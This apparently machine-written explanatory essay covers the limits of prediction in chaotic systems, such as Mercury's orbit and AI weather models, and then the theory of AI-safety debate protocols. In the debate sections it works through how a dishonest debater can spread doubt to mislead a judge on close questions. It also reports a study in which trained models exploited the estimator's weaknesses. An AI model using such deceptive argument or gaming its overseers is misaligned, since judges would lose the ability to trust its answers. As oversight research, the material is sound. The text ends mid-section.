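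Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only τ ln 2, or 3.5 million years, however small the error already is. If astronomers knew Mercury's position to within the width of an atom, they could forecast its orbit for about 240 million years. To reach five billion years, they would need the position in metres to more than 420 decimal places. They would also need to include every other influence just as precisely, down to the pull of the smallest asteroid.

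The shape of a planet's orbit stays predictable for longer than the planet's position on it. Nobody can say which side of the Sun Mercury will be on in 170 million years, but its orbit will probably look much as it does today. Laskar found that over periods longer than 500 million years, the eccentricities of the inner planets spread out like a random walk, in which many small, unpredictable steps sometimes add up to a large change. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) notes that moving Mercury's starting position by a few centimetres can determine whether it stays in the solar system, and that no simple mechanism predicts which starting positions are unstable.

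### When there is a boundary almost everywhere

Suppose an iron pendulum swings over two magnets until it comes to rest above one of them. You could map its starting points, colouring each one red or blue according to which magnet the pendulum stops above. The red points form one basin and the blue points the other, and the line between them is the basin boundary.

If the boundary is a smooth curve and you can measure the starting point to within an error ε, you are unsure of the outcome only when the start lies within ε of the curve. Halving the error halves the share of uncertain starts. But in many chaotic systems the boundary is a fractal, with thin strips of red and blue between each other at every magnification. The share of uncertain starts is then

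*f*(ε) ≈ *C* ε^α,

where *C* is a constant. Grebogi, McDonald, Ott and Yorke introduced α in 1983 as the uncertainty exponent. As *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) explains, it runs from 1 for a smooth boundary down to 0 for a completely fractal one.

The exponent α depends on the dimension of the boundary. Covering a boundary of dimension *d* takes about ε^(−*d*) boxes of width ε. In *n* dimensions each box has a volume of ε^*n*, so together they fill a volume of about ε^(*n*−*d*), which gives α = *n* − *d*. On a flat map, a smooth curve has α = 2 − 1 = 1, and a crinkled boundary of dimension 1.9 has α = 2 − 1.9 = 0.1.

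To make the uncertain share ten times smaller, you need a new error ε′ for which (ε′/ε)^α = 1/10, or

ε′ = ε × 10^(−1/α).

With α = 0.1, cutting the uncertain share to a tenth requires an error ten billion (10¹⁰) times smaller. If you knew the starting position to within a millimetre, you would have to measure it to within a thousandth of the width of an atom. Halving the error reduces the uncertain share by only 7 percent.

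| Boundary | α | Improvement in measurement that cuts the uncertain share tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 1 | 10 times |
| Cantor set (a line with its middle third removed over and over) | 0.37 | about 500 times |
| Two coupled model neurons | 0.18 | about 400,000 times |
| Boundary of dimension 1.9 on a flat map | 0.1 | 10 billion times |
| Hénon map (a standard two-variable example of chaos) | 0.07 | over 200 trillion times |

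The figure for the neurons comes from *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025). The figure for the Hénon map comes from *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) and is for one choice of settings.

A basin boundary is a kind of threshold, and the distance from the true start to the nearest boundary is the margin. A packet of rice has only one threshold, at 500 grams, and most packets are well away from it. A fractal boundary can pass close to a large share of possible starts, so a question about the outcome may be on a knife edge for most of them. That share also depends on *C*. *Basin entropy* (2016) criticises the uncertainty exponent for this reason, since two systems with smooth boundaries both have α = 1 even if one has far more boundary than the other.

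You can sort Mercury's possible starting positions by whether the planet survives for five billion years, much as you can sort the pendulum's by where it comes to rest. These groups aren't strictly basins, because the planets never come to rest. If a few centimetres can separate a stable start from an unstable one, measuring Mercury's position ten times more precisely would probably leave the chance of instability at about 1 percent.

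### Weather forecasts and the butterfly effect

Weather forecasters face sensitive dependence within days, and they soon find out whether they were right. Their problem is in one respect worse than Mercury's, because each improvement helps less than the last. Astronomers gain another 3.5 million years of prediction each time they halve their error. In the atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so each halving gains less time than the one before. If the first halving gained a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, all the halvings together could never add more than two days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and they have traditionally put the limit of day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

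AI weather models, which learn from about 40 years of records, now forecast at least as well as the best physics-based models. But Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models lack the butterfly effect. When the researchers made tiny changes to the starting weather, the resulting differences grew at a steady rate, however small the changes were.

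To find out why, they ran four published versions of the Pangu-Weather model, which move the forecast forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in a physics-based model, and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and his co-authors think that widely spaced snapshots leave out the fast, small motions that spread errors, so a model trained on them can learn the average effect of those motions without their errors. They saw the same pattern in a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained only on the slow variables, at wide intervals, forecast them about seven times better than one trained on the full data.

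These results make it harder to say where the limit is. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) puts it beyond a month, but a limit measured in a model without the butterfly effect may reflect the model rather than the atmosphere. An earlier estimate that learning to forecast from past weather would take 10³⁰ years of records was too pessimistic. Forty years are enough, perhaps partly because the models forecast broad patterns and ignore much of the small-scale detail. A chaotic system can therefore be predictable for one question and not for another. Forecasters can say whether high pressure will cover France next Thursday, but not whether it will rain on a particular street at noon.

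### How well astronomers know the 1 percent

Nobody can say whether Mercury's orbit will stay stable, but we can use simulations to estimate how often it would, much as we can use weather records to find how often it rains in Paris in October without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next October.

Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, ran two new sets of 2,750 simulations. They left out the Moon and Pluto, used a simpler form of general relativity, and advanced the planets in different time steps from Laskar and Gastineau. They counted Mercury's orbit as unstable once it came within 0.01 of the Earth–Sun distance of Venus. Despite these differences, their results were statistically consistent with the 2009 runs and with 1,600 others from 2015. They pooled all 9,601 and found that the chance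 of instability grows almost tenfold every two billion years:

| Years from now | Chance that Mercury's orbit has become unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01% |
| 2 billion | 0.03% |
| 3 billion | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 0.3% |
| 5 billion | 0.85% |

These figures come from their fitted formula, and the first is an extrapolation because no run became unstable in its first 1.3 billion years. The standard error of the five-billion-year figure, based on the number of runs, is about 0.09 percentage points.

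Other work has moved the estimate both up and down. In *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets*, Mogavero and Laskar (2021) used faster, simplified equations to simulate 10,560 possible futures. They put the chance that Mercury's eccentricity passes 0.7 between 0.32 and 0.62 percent, with 98 percent confidence, compared with 0.57 to 1.48 percent for the 2009 runs. The two ranges barely overlap, and the simplified equations may partly explain why.

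Most earlier simulations treated the solar system as isolated, but about 19 stars pass within three light years or so of the Sun every million years. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (Kaib and Raymond, 2025) found that these encounters increase the odds of losing Mercury by 50 to 80 percent, which would raise an estimate of 0.8 to 1 percent to roughly 1.2 to 1.8 percent. Most of the danger comes from rare close passes. In one run, a star a quarter as heavy as the Sun passed within 55 times the Earth–Sun distance, less than twice as far out as Neptune, and every inner planet eventually collided with something or left the solar system. *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* (2022) included only weak encounters, and Mercury hit Venus in 20 of its 1,920 runs, or 1.0 percent. The usual figure is still about 1 percent, and *Terminal instability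 of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) repeats it.

The percentage hardly depends on Mercury's exact starting position, but leaving out relativity changes it sixtyfold. Numerical errors can also distort it. An earlier set of about 1,000 runs with eight-day time steps produced significantly more instability around four billion years from now than most other sets, probably because the steps were too long.

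### What Alice and Bob can argue about

Suppose Alice says Mercury's orbit will stay stable for five billion years, and Bob says it will not. Bob can show the judge a simulation that obeys the laws of physics, fits every measurement and ends with Mercury hitting Venus. In 1994 Laskar built such a future on purpose. He simulated the planets for 500 million years, shifted the result by 15 metres in four different ways, simulated all five versions for another 500 million years, and kept the one in which Mercury's orbit was most elongated. After 13 rounds, its eccentricity had passed 0.9. A shift of 15 metres that far in the future corresponds to a change today much smaller than an atom, so no measurement could rule out Bob's example.

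Alice can show about 99 stable futures for each of Bob's unstable ones. Neither can tell which future is the real one, because that depends on digits that nobody has measured and no argument can supply. Breaking the claim into subclaims doesn't help. If Alice states where Mercury will be after one billion years, then after two, she can't know whether she is right, and Bob can't refute her.

Chaos makes an outcome impossible to calculate, but the odds can still be very uneven. A judge who answers "stable" will be right with a probability of about 99 percent, whereas a judge asked whether Harris would win could do little better than a coin toss. Another question about Mercury has nearly even odds. Mogavero and Laskar put the chance that its eccentricity passes 0.35 within five billion years between 48.5 and 50.8 percent. Even 10,560 simulations are not enough to show whether that probability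 is above or below one half.

Alice and Bob can have a much more useful debate about the distribution of outcomes. Suppose Alice claims that about 1 percent of futures are unstable and cites the 2009 runs. Bob repeats one of her unstable runs with a different time step, and Mercury survives. Neither has made a mistake, because changing the time step has the same effect as slightly changing the starting position. To test Alice's claim, Bob has to repeat the whole set, and the judge can then count the unstable runs to see whether their share stays the same. Bob can also object that Alice left out passing stars, and the judge can ask for runs that include them.

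A real dispute of this kind concerned the Earth's future orbit. In 2009, Laskar and Gastineau found that the Earth's orbit became unstable in one of 2,501 runs. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) reported no such case in 1,600 runs and raised the question of whether the 2009 simulation had followed Mercury's close encounters accurately enough. A debater could test that by recomputing the encounters with shorter time steps. The counts alone do not contradict each other, because if the true rate were one in 2,501, there would still be a 53 percent chance of seeing no unstable case in 1,600 runs.

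A question about the distribution can also be too close to call. The evidence clearly puts Mercury's chance of instability between 0.1 and 10 percent, but whether it is above 1 percent depends on how much passing stars matter. Nobody can score these forecasts against outcomes, as people do with election forecasts, because there is only one solar system and its outcome won't be known for five billion years.

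More computing can at least reduce the sampling error. Making the standard error of the percentage ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, or about a million, which is a lot of computing but possible. If a fractal boundary has α = 0.1, the same improvement in predicting a single outcome would require measurements ten billion times more precise, which isn't possible.

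## How a small margin defeats a debate between bounded debaters

In the cases so far, Alice and Bob could keep saying true things without helping the judge decide. We can quantify this difficulty in prover-estimator debate, where Alice, now the prover, breaks claims into subclaims and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. For a simple enough claim, we can work out how Bob can deny a true answer, how much he loses by lying, and how many debates it takes to detect the lie.

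### What the protocol guarantees

The stakes are highest at the end, when the judge decides the last claim and Alice can win up to 1 point. Each earlier round has stakes 1/ρ as large as the round after it, where ρ is the greatest fragility the designers allow in an argument. Alice can also win an opening reward. She answers yes or no, Bob gives a probability of yes, and the protocol randomly draws yes or no using that probability. If the draw matches her answer, she gets 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points, where *d* is the depth, or the number of times she breaks a claim down.

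In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these rewards:

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answers to her own subclaims, and her breakdown is ρ-stable at every level, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. This holds against any Bob, however much computing he has.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average payoff below *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *c* is the share of questions she answers correctly. The slack η shrinks as Bob gets more computing.

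Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly. Suppose each of the two conditions for completeness fails on at most 1 percent of questions, and η and any slack left by imperfect training are below 1 percent of the honest payoff. Once neither side can gain much by changing strategy, with Bob responding to Alice, she answers fewer than 5 percent of questions wrongly. This bound is an average over all questions, so if knife-edge questions make up 1 percent of the total, Alice could get all of them wrong without violating the guarantee.

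Bob can counter a dishonest Alice without knowing the answers, but he needs probabilities whose errors she cannot predict on average. The proof constructs them by playing Alice against herself and correcting the errors she finds. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers, but it needs few enough corrections to show that a Bob of limited size exists. Bob must also know about as much as Alice. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Irving agreed that a much stronger prover could make arguments that Bob could not defend against.

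Only the completeness result requires stability, so without stability the protocol can miss true answers but does not reward false ones. This is safe only if people treat the question as undecided when a debater fails to establish an answer. If Alice cannot establish that the benefits of the PFAS limits exceed the costs, a regulator who concludes that they do not may be wrong.

### A majority of five facts

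Suppose the main claim is that most of five facts are true. Each fact might be that a particular witness described an accident correctly. Three of the five witnesses did, so the claim is true by a margin of one.

Bob wants to deny the main claim. He admits that the other two witnesses were wrong, gives each of the three good ones a 2/3 chance of being right, and says that exactly one of the three is wrong. These estimates are consistent, since three chances of 2/3 add up to two correct witnesses. Each estimate is off by at most 1/3, but together they treat the main claim as certainly false when it is true, which is an error of 1, so ρ = 3.

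If four witnesses are right, Bob has to say that two of the four are wrong, and if all five are right, that three are. Either way, his estimates for the individual witnesses have to be further from the truth:

| Facts that are true | What Bob has to say | Probability he gives each true fact | His error on each | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Exactly one of the three is false | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
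| 4 of 5 | Exactly two of the four are false | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | Exactly three of the five are false | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/3 |

A one-vote majority becomes more fragile as the number of facts grows. If the number of facts *q* is odd, that majority consists of (*q* + 1)/2 true facts. Bob can spread a single false claim over all of them, so ρ = (*q* + 1)/2.

### Why Bob has no better lie

These values of ρ are correct only if no other set of estimates does more damage for the same error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ-stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. This quantity comes from query complexity, the study of how many inputs an algorithm must read.

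Let *f* be the rule that turns the answers to the *q* facts into an answer to the main claim. A set of facts *B* is a sensitive block if reversing all of its answers changes the result of *f*. With three true facts out of five, each true fact is a sensitive block by itself. With four, each pair of true facts is a sensitive block.

Give each sensitive block a weight *w*_B. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight,

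maximise Σ *w*_B over all sensitive blocks *B*,

subject to *w*_B ≥ 0 for every *B*, and, for every fact *i*, Σ *w*_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain *i*.

To turn the weights into a lie, Bob says that with probability ε*w*_B the facts in *B*, and no others, are the reverse of what they really are. The second condition keeps his error on each fact to at most ε. The chance he gives to the wrong main answer is ε times the total weight, so the largest total weight is ρ. (This works as long as his probabilities add up to no more than 1.)

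With three true facts, each single-fact block can have a weight of 1, for a total of 3. With four, there are six pairs, and each fact belongs to three of them, so each pair can have a weight of 1/3, for a total of 2. With five, there are ten sets of three, and each fact belongs to six of them, so each set can have a weight of 1/6, for a total of 5/3. Fractional weights matter in this last case because, if Bob could use only whole blocks that do not overlap, he could fit just one set of three into five facts, for a total of 1.

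We can check that no other weights do better by assigning each fact a nonnegative number, so that the numbers in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Li and colleagues use the result that the smallest possible total of these numbers equals the largest possible total weight. With four true facts, assigning 1/2 to each is enough, because any reversal of the majority has to remove at least two of them. These numbers add up to 2, so ρ cannot be more than 2.

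The same reasoning covers any rule that requires at least *m* true facts. If *k* facts are true, overturning the claim means removing *k* − *m* + 1 of them, so

ρ = *k* / (*k* − *m* + 1).

Here *k* − *m* is the number of true facts the claim could lose and still hold. When five facts are true, ρ is 1 if the claim needs only one of them, 5/3 if it needs three, 5/2 if it needs four, and 5 if it needs all five.

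### Following the lie through three levels

A real argument has several levels. Suppose that each of the five facts is true if most of five smaller facts are true, and so on down, and that every true claim holds by one vote, three to two. If Alice breaks claims down three times, there are 125 small facts at the bottom.

Bob starts by giving the main claim, which is true, a probability of 0. He then gives each of the three facts behind it, all true, a probability of 2/3. Alice picks one, says that 2/3 is too low, and breaks it into three smaller facts, which are also true. Bob says there is a 1/3 chance that exactly one of these is false, which matches his earlier 2/3 and gives each smaller fact a probability of 8/9. At the next level, he gives each fact 26/27. The judge then checks a single fact and finds that it is true. Bob's estimate is off by 1/27, so Alice wins only 1/27 of a point,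 even though Bob was completely wrong about the main claim.

Suppose Alice is the liar. She says three of the five facts are true, but one of the three is false, and nobody can tell which. The false fact has the same flaw inside it, and so on at each level below. An honest Bob should say 2/3, 8/9 and 26/27, as the dishonest one did, and this time he is right. In 26 debates out of 27, the judge finds the last fact true, and the debate looks the same as when Alice was honest.

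| | Judge finds the last fact true | Judge finds it false | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim true, Bob lying | Always: Alice gains 1/27 | Never | 1/27 |
| Main claim false, Bob honest | 26 times in 27: Alice gains 1/27 | Once in 27: Alice loses 26/27 | 0 |

One debate will therefore seldom show which debater is lying. It takes dozens of debates to distinguish a small, steady gain from an average gain of zero.

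A wider margin makes lies easier to catch. If Alice claims at every level that all five facts are true when most are false, at least three of the five are false each time. Choosing facts at random then leads the judge to a false one in at least 27 of 125 debates, or more than one in five.

### What the small margin costs

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the depth, and the honest payoff shrinks in the same way. The table gives both for a depth of three, with the protocol set for the ρ in each row. The last two rows use 99 facts at each level instead of five.

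| True facts at each level | ρ | Debates per exposed lie (ρ³) | Guaranteed honest payoff (1/ρ⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.67 | 4.6 | about 1/8 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8 | 1/16 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 27 | 1/81 |
| 66 of 99 | 3.9 | 59 | about 1/227 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 125,000 | 1/6,250,000 |

The difference grows as the argument gets deeper. At depth six, exposing a lie takes about 21 debates when all five facts are true and 729 when three are.

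Bob also needs more computing power. The slack η has to be small compared with the honest payoff, or a dishonest Alice might get as high a payoff as an honest one. In the proof, the size of Bob's strategy grows with 1/η², so reducing the honest payoff from about 1/8 to 1/81 makes that strategy about 110 times as large. If Bob's computing power is fixed and the honest payoff falls below η, the soundness result no longer shows that Alice does better by being honest, so the protocol's safety on close questions also depends on Bob's resources.

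The number of facts at each level is a bigger obstacle. Bob has to say how the facts are related, and *q* facts have 2^*q* possible combinations of answers. The size of his strategy includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about 33,000 for five facts, a billion for ten and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99. The proof requires a strategy this large in the worst case, but a trained model may find good estimates with much less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much computation Bob actually needs.

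Alice cannot always avoid a wide sum by dividing it into narrow ones. If she splits 25 facts into five groups of five and takes the majority of the group majorities, she can win with only nine true facts, three in each of three groups, even though the other 16 are false.

Alice can instead divide a count into halves and state the lead in each, as with the Florida ballots. Both statements must be true, so ρ is 2 at every level, and the factor in Bob's work is only 64. But reaching a single ballot takes 23 levels, and the guaranteed payoff falls to 1/2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. If Alice presents the whole election as one majority, ρ is about 10,800. Exposing a lie then takes about 10,800 debates instead of 8 million. But the guaranteed payoff is even smaller, about one in 117 million, and the factor in Bob's work becomes 2 to the power of 18 million.

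The argument so far describes which strategies the rewards favour, but training may not find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate on long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory as carefully as they could, but the models did not learn to be truthful. Some exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and others settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou think gradient-based training does not reliably reach the equilibrium the theorems describe. Since the tasks had checkable answers, closeness is not the obvious explanation. Training would probably do worse on close questions, because they give honest play the smallest reward.

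### When the rewards assume a wider margin

The designers have to choose ρ before they know how close each question is. Suppose they choose 2, which is enough when four out of five facts are true, but Alice gets a question on which only three out of five are true at every level. She answers yes and says each time that Bob's estimate is too low, which is her strategy in the completeness proof.

Bob again starts at 0 and gives each true fact a probability of 2/3. When Alice picks one and breaks it into three true facts, he says that exactly one of the three is false, which lowers his probability for the chosen fact from 2/3 to 0. Alice had named the opposite direction, so she loses points. Bob does the same in the next round.

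| Stage | Change in Bob's probability | Alice's gain if ρ is set to 3 | Alice's gain if ρ is set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening reward | none | 0 | 0 |
| First round | 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second round | 2/3 to 0 | −2/27 | −1/6 |
| Third round | 2/3 to 0 | −2/9 | −1/3 |
| Judge decides | 2/3 to 1 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| Total | | +1/27 | −1/6 |

When ρ is 3, Alice gains more from the judge's decision than she lost earlier. Bob loses 1/27, three times the 1/81 he would have lost by telling the truth. When ρ is 2, the stakes grow too slowly to make up for Alice's earlier losses, and she loses a sixth of a point overall for correctly defending a true answer.

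She could avoid the loss by saying that Bob's 2/3 is about right. But he hears this before he gives his next estimates, so he can go back to the truth without penalty. Her best guaranteed score is therefore zero, which is also about what a false answer earns. So an honest strategy that works when four facts are true has no guaranteed advantage when three are.

The designers could choose a large ρ to be safe, but this reduces the guaranteed payoff on every question. With ρ set to 3, an honest Alice gets only 1/81 from an honest Bob when all five facts are true.

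### When the judge can be wrong

The theorems assume that the judge's last answer is correct and that an honest Alice knows whether her subclaims are true. People and models make mistakes, but stability limits how far the mistakes can spread. If each fact at the bottom has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, each claim one level up has at most a ρ percent chance, and after three levels the limit is ρ³ percent. That limit is about 5 percent when all five facts are true, 8 percent when four are, and 27 percent when three are. If the judge is wrong 4 percent of the time, the limit for three true facts exceeds 100 percent, so there is no guarantee.

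These are worst cases, but a bias that judges share can come close to them. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving replied that safety depends first on whether the complete argument, with every branch checked, still gives an acceptable answer despite the judge's errors, and only then on whether debate reaches that answer. When the majority is close, a bias that affects one true fact in three is enough to defeat the complete argument.

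### What the 2025 definition missed

The stability definition in the 2025 preprint limited the error in each conditional probability, meaning the probability Bob gives a subclaim when he knows the earlier answers. It also required errors in the subclaims to shrink as they passed up to the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, 90 percent confidence in each subclaim should produce, say, 95 percent confidence in the main claim.

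The majority with all five facts true illustrates the problem with this definition. If each fact has at most a 20 percent chance of being false, whatever the earlier facts turn out to be, the chance that three or more are false is at most 5.8 percent. That is less than a third of the error allowed for each fact, so the majority looks very stable.

Bob can do more damage by linking the facts. He says there is a 1/3 chance that exactly three of the five are false, and that otherwise all are true. Each fact still has only a 20 percent chance of being false, but the chance that a majority are false is now 33 percent. Once one fact turns out to be false, the next has a 50 percent chance of being false. The old definition did not count this lie because 50 percent is outside the limit, even though the error on each fact, taken by itself, is still only 20 percent.

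The 2026 definition allows any links between the subclaims, so it counts the lie. Under this definition the five facts have ρ = 5/3, and errors can grow from the subclaims to the main claim. The corrected protocol does not require errors to shrink, but a larger ρ lowers the payoffs. The correction also increased the factor in Bob's work from 2^(2*q*) to 2^(3*q*).

### Barnes's objection under the new definition

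Barnes objected that the protocol excludes every argument in which errors accumulate, and this was true under the older definition. If a conclusion needs two steps, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has a 19 percent chance of being wrong. The older definition required less than 10 percent, so even this two-step argument failed it.

The new definition allows these arguments, but they multiply Bob's work and leave Alice with a small guaranteed payoff. If Alice presents a proof with a hundred necessary steps all at once, Bob's work contains a factor of 2³⁰⁰, which makes it infeasible. If she divides the proof in half seven times, ρ is 2 at each level, the factor is 64, and her guaranteed payoff is 1/256. Training on the divided proof looks possible.

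But the debate saves very little work. When a hundred-step proof has a single bad step that nobody can locate, choosing halves at random leads the judge to it about once in 128 debates. Checking one step at random without a debate would find it once in 100 tries. For a proof with a million steps, either method finds the bad step about once in a million tries. Barnes's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, because the protocol accepts long chains but does no better on them than random checking.

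In the same discussion, Barnes suggested a more general way to compare arguments, based on how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is dishonest. By that standard, a one-vote majority is better than a chain of the same size, in which every fact is necessary. With 125 small facts on three levels, a lie hidden in the chain may show up only once in 125 debates. If each claim instead needs three true facts out of five and has exactly three, the lie shows up once in 27 debates. Such a claim has no true facts to spare either, but it depends on only three of the five.

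Irving replied that stability is not enough unless Alice also knows the answers. Mathematicians can rewrite a claim as a huge number of overlapping subclaims, so that a few errors hardly matter. The argument would then be stable, but Alice might be unable to work out whether the subclaims were true.

Barnes also said that the protocol does not solve the examples that led her to identify the obfuscated arguments problem. She had always wanted a way to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and one of her hopes is for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where to find a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol would help with the example of 50 papers out of 99 if both debaters had read every paper and knew what each one showed, because Bob could then be required to name the bad paper instead of spreading his doubt over all 50. It would not help with the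 costs and benefits of the PFAS limits, because an honest Bob who thought the total was slightly too high would not know which estimates to blame.

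## What longer debates, other protocols and more evidence can change

Prover-estimator debate's trouble with close questions might come from its particular rules, in which case better rules could remove it, or it might affect every debate. Li and colleagues designed a different protocol for the same class of problems and proved that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can do much better.

### Rejecting claims that are too sensitive

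In this protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply the main claim. Bob calculates ρ for those answers, and if it is above a limit the designers set in advance, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, and Alice breaks it down in the same way. After *d* levels, the judge checks the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

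Bob can pick a subclaim without knowing which ones are true. His calculation of ρ gives each subclaim a number, like the 1/2 for each of the four correct witnesses, and he picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its number. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block. The numbers in that block add up to at least 1, and all the numbers add up to ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer. Over *d* levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. Alice wins every time if her claim is true, its ρ is within the limit at every level, and she knows the answers to her subclaims.

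These guarantees hold for each question, whereas the soundness of prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. People can therefore repeat the debate on a single question until they are confident of the answer. They need a number of repetitions proportional to ρ*ᵈ*, or to ρ*ᵈ* times the logarithm of the problem's size if the chance of missing a lie has to be tiny.

Suppose the limit on ρ is 4 and the question is again whether most of 99 papers support a drug. To defend a yes, Alice has to claim at least 66 supporting papers, because a claim of 65 has a ρ of 65/16, which is just over 4. Defending a no would likewise take 66 papers on the other side. If 60 papers support the drug, she loses whichever answer she gives, because she cannot honestly claim 66 papers on either side.

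The table shows how the choice of limit affects this question. The last column assumes three levels of argument, each with the same limit.

| Limit on ρ | Numbers of supporting papers for which Alice can defend neither answer | Debates needed to catch a lie with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 97 | 23 |
| 4 | 34 to 65 | 191 |
| 10 | 45 to 54 | about 3,000 |
| 50 | none | about 375,000 |

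Designers can make the undecided range as narrow as they like by running more debates. They should also record why Alice lost. If the judge found her last answer false, she was probably lying, but if Bob showed that her claim was too sensitive, the true answer could still be yes or no.

### Why Bob cannot manage with fewer checks

Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the drug, and Bob and the judge can look up ten papers in any way they like. At least one of the 50 supporting papers then has at most a 10/50, or 20 percent, chance of being looked up. If that paper had found the opposite, only 49 would support the drug, and there would be no majority. But Bob and the judge would still see the same evidence at least 80 percent of the time, so their chance of answering yes can differ by at most 20 percentage points between the two cases.

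To be right 90 percent of the time in both cases, they need a difference of 80 percentage points, which takes at least 40 papers. Li and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for arguments with several levels. There, *m* checks can change the chance of a yes by at most *m*/ρ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of levels and ρ is its lowest value at any step. If an argument has three levels and 99 subclaims decide each step by 50 to 49, being right 90 percent of the time takes at least 100,000 checks. If they decide each step by 66 to 33, it takes at least 47.

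The lower bound is nearly as high as the number of debates their own protocol needs, so they call the protocol instance-optimal. A faster computer would not help Bob, because the bound counts only the papers he and the judge look up.

This result assumes that Bob and the judge can learn what a paper shows only by looking it up, and that nobody can predict the answer. It also assumes that the checks at the bottom of the argument are all different, since one check could settle many subclaims if they all rested on the same fact.

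### When both debaters know every fact

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) counts only what the judge reads and assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and know the whole input. Under these assumptions the margin makes no difference, as in the example where Alice and Bob halved the Florida ballots.

In an election with 6 million ballots, counting takes about 30 million elementary operations, such as adding two binary digits. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one he says is wrong. The judge reads 25 bits to learn which operation Bob named, then 3 more for its two inputs and its output. These 28 bits are enough for the judge to decide, because if Alice has named the wrong winner, at least one of her results must be wrong, and Bob can find it.

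The judge could not read much less than this. When the answer can depend on every ballot, the judge must read at least 23 bits here, and choosing at random what to read lowers that minimum by at most about three bits.

For the 99 papers, the same method takes about 12 bits if both debaters know what every paper shows. Without that knowledge, Bob and the judge have to look up at least 40 papers between them. The two results are consistent because the 12-bit figure leaves out all the reading Bob did before the debate. The main obstacle is therefore what the debaters know, not how much the judge can read.

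Debaters don't need unlimited computing power to settle a vote count, because an ordinary computer with a correct record of every ballot can check 30 million operations quickly. Unlimited computing power matters when the subclaims are hard, such as whether a huge number has a factor in a certain range. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open how much a judge has to read when the debaters' computing power is limited.

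Li and colleagues mention an older protocol, doubly-efficient debate, that lies between these cases. The judge answers a single question, but the debaters must work through every branch of the argument. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, three levels produce about 970,000 claims at the bottom, which AI systems could plausibly handle, while six levels produce about 940 billion. So debaters with limited computing power can settle some knife-edge questions, as long as the whole argument is short enough to write out and they can predict how the judge would answer each part.

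### Checking one AI system without an opponent

Debate works only if the two systems are about equally capable and at least one of them has a reason to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that these conditions are always realistic. In their alternative, a single AI system must prove its answer to a judge who makes spot checks.

The first method from Chen and her co-authors works when the answer would stay the same even if a small share ε of the underlying facts were wrong. The version with the fewest checks requires roughly 1/ε of them and is secure against a dishonest system with limited computing power. A majority of 66 out of 99 papers would hold even if 16 of them were wrong, so a few checks are enough, but a single wrong paper would overturn a majority of 50. Chen and her co-authors also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this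 kind works for every computation. The difficult case is an answer that depends on every fact being right. The judge then has to check them all, so removing the opponent doesn't make close questions easier.

Their second method needs no margin, so it can verify a one-vote lead as easily as a landslide. It does require the facts to be values of a low-degree polynomial, but any database can be encoded in this form. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree almost everywhere, so altering a single record changes nearly all the encoded values, and a judge who checks one random value will almost certainly notice the change. If the encoding of 6 million ballots uses arithmetic with about a billion possible values, a false record would pass this check at most about 23 times in a billion.

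However, someone must first compute the encoding honestly from all the ballots, and this guarantee also covers only systems with limited computing power. Human judgment has no known structure of this kind. Li and colleagues doubt that methods that rely on a computation's inner workings can be adapted to human judgment, because that would be like reading the code behind a person's opinions.

### What longer debates add

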